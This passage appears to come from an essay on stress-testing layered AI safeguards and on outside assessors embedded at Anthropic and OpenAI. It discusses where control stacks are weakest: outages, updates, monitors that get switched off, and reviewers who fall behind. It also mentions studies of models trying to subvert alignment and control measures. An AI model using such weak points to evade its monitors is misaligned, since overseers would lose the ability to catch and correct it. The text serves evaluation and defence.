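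A test could make a stack look stronger than it is if the tester gives the model playing the adversary poor supporting software. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, notes that better supporting software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Testers should also report results separately for each type of attack and each operating condition, as Littlewood and Strigini wanted. With ten types of attack and ten conditions, 300 attempts at each combination would add up to 30,000. If the developer can't run that many, it makes sense to start with conditions that an adversary could recognise or bring about.

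Picking out the worst result can mislead, because some results will look bad by chance. Suppose the true miss rate is 1% in each of 20 conditions, and a tester makes 30 attempts in each. About half the time, at least one condition will show two or more misses, an apparent miss rate of about 7% or more. The tester should repeat the worst-looking conditions with fresh attempts before deciding that they are weak.

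Outages and updates deserve their own tests, because layers are most likely to be weak then. A developer can simulate an outage by switching off a monitor in a copy of the system, or by sending reviewers five times the usual number of alerts, and see what the remaining layers miss. Repeating a short test after every update would catch a layer that someone had forgotten to switch back on.

To find common causes, the developer can list what each layer depends on, such as a login, a team or a software service, and look for anything that appears more than once. In the Hugging Face incident, such a list might have shown that two kinds of isolation relied on the same package service. The developer can then disable each shared item in turn. With 20 shared items, this takes 20 tests, and trying every pair takes another 190.

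Finally, a test report should state how many tasks or days the player could pass up, what it could see, and whether it lost anything by declining. As the table for the control evaluation shows, a miss rate of 3.5% could mean that the stack is strong or that the player had no chance to wait.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that tests its own safeguards has an interest in a good result. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies.

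Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do.

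METR can examine Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives as examples customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

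An early report shows how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, without taking payment, studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, although METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

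OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, covers the four assessors OpenAI chose: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is the most relevant work to a patient adversary. It describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to align or control them. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

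*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

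METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitors before, and the two have provisionally agreed on another assessment of them. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

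Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public may learn least about the models whose safeguards OpenAI is still developing.

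OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible when a finding describes a weakness that an adversary could exploit.

Critics think OpenAI gives its assessors too little access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks the promise has not been met. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before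 they can discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The limits on talking to staff could matter a great deal in a search for bad days. Every employee at the Russian institute knew about Thursdays, but a visitor who read only the security plan might not have. Ordinary staff at an AI company may likewise know when reviewers fall behind or that engineers often switch off a particular monitor, and the internal chat is a likely place for them to mention it.

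A long stay also helps. If bad days come at random and average one in fifty, an assessor who stays for six weeks has a 43% chance of seeing no bad days, while an assessor who stays for four months has a 9% chance. But the published plans concentrate on models, training and monitors. To learn how the whole stack performs on a bad day, an assessor who is present has to test it that day.
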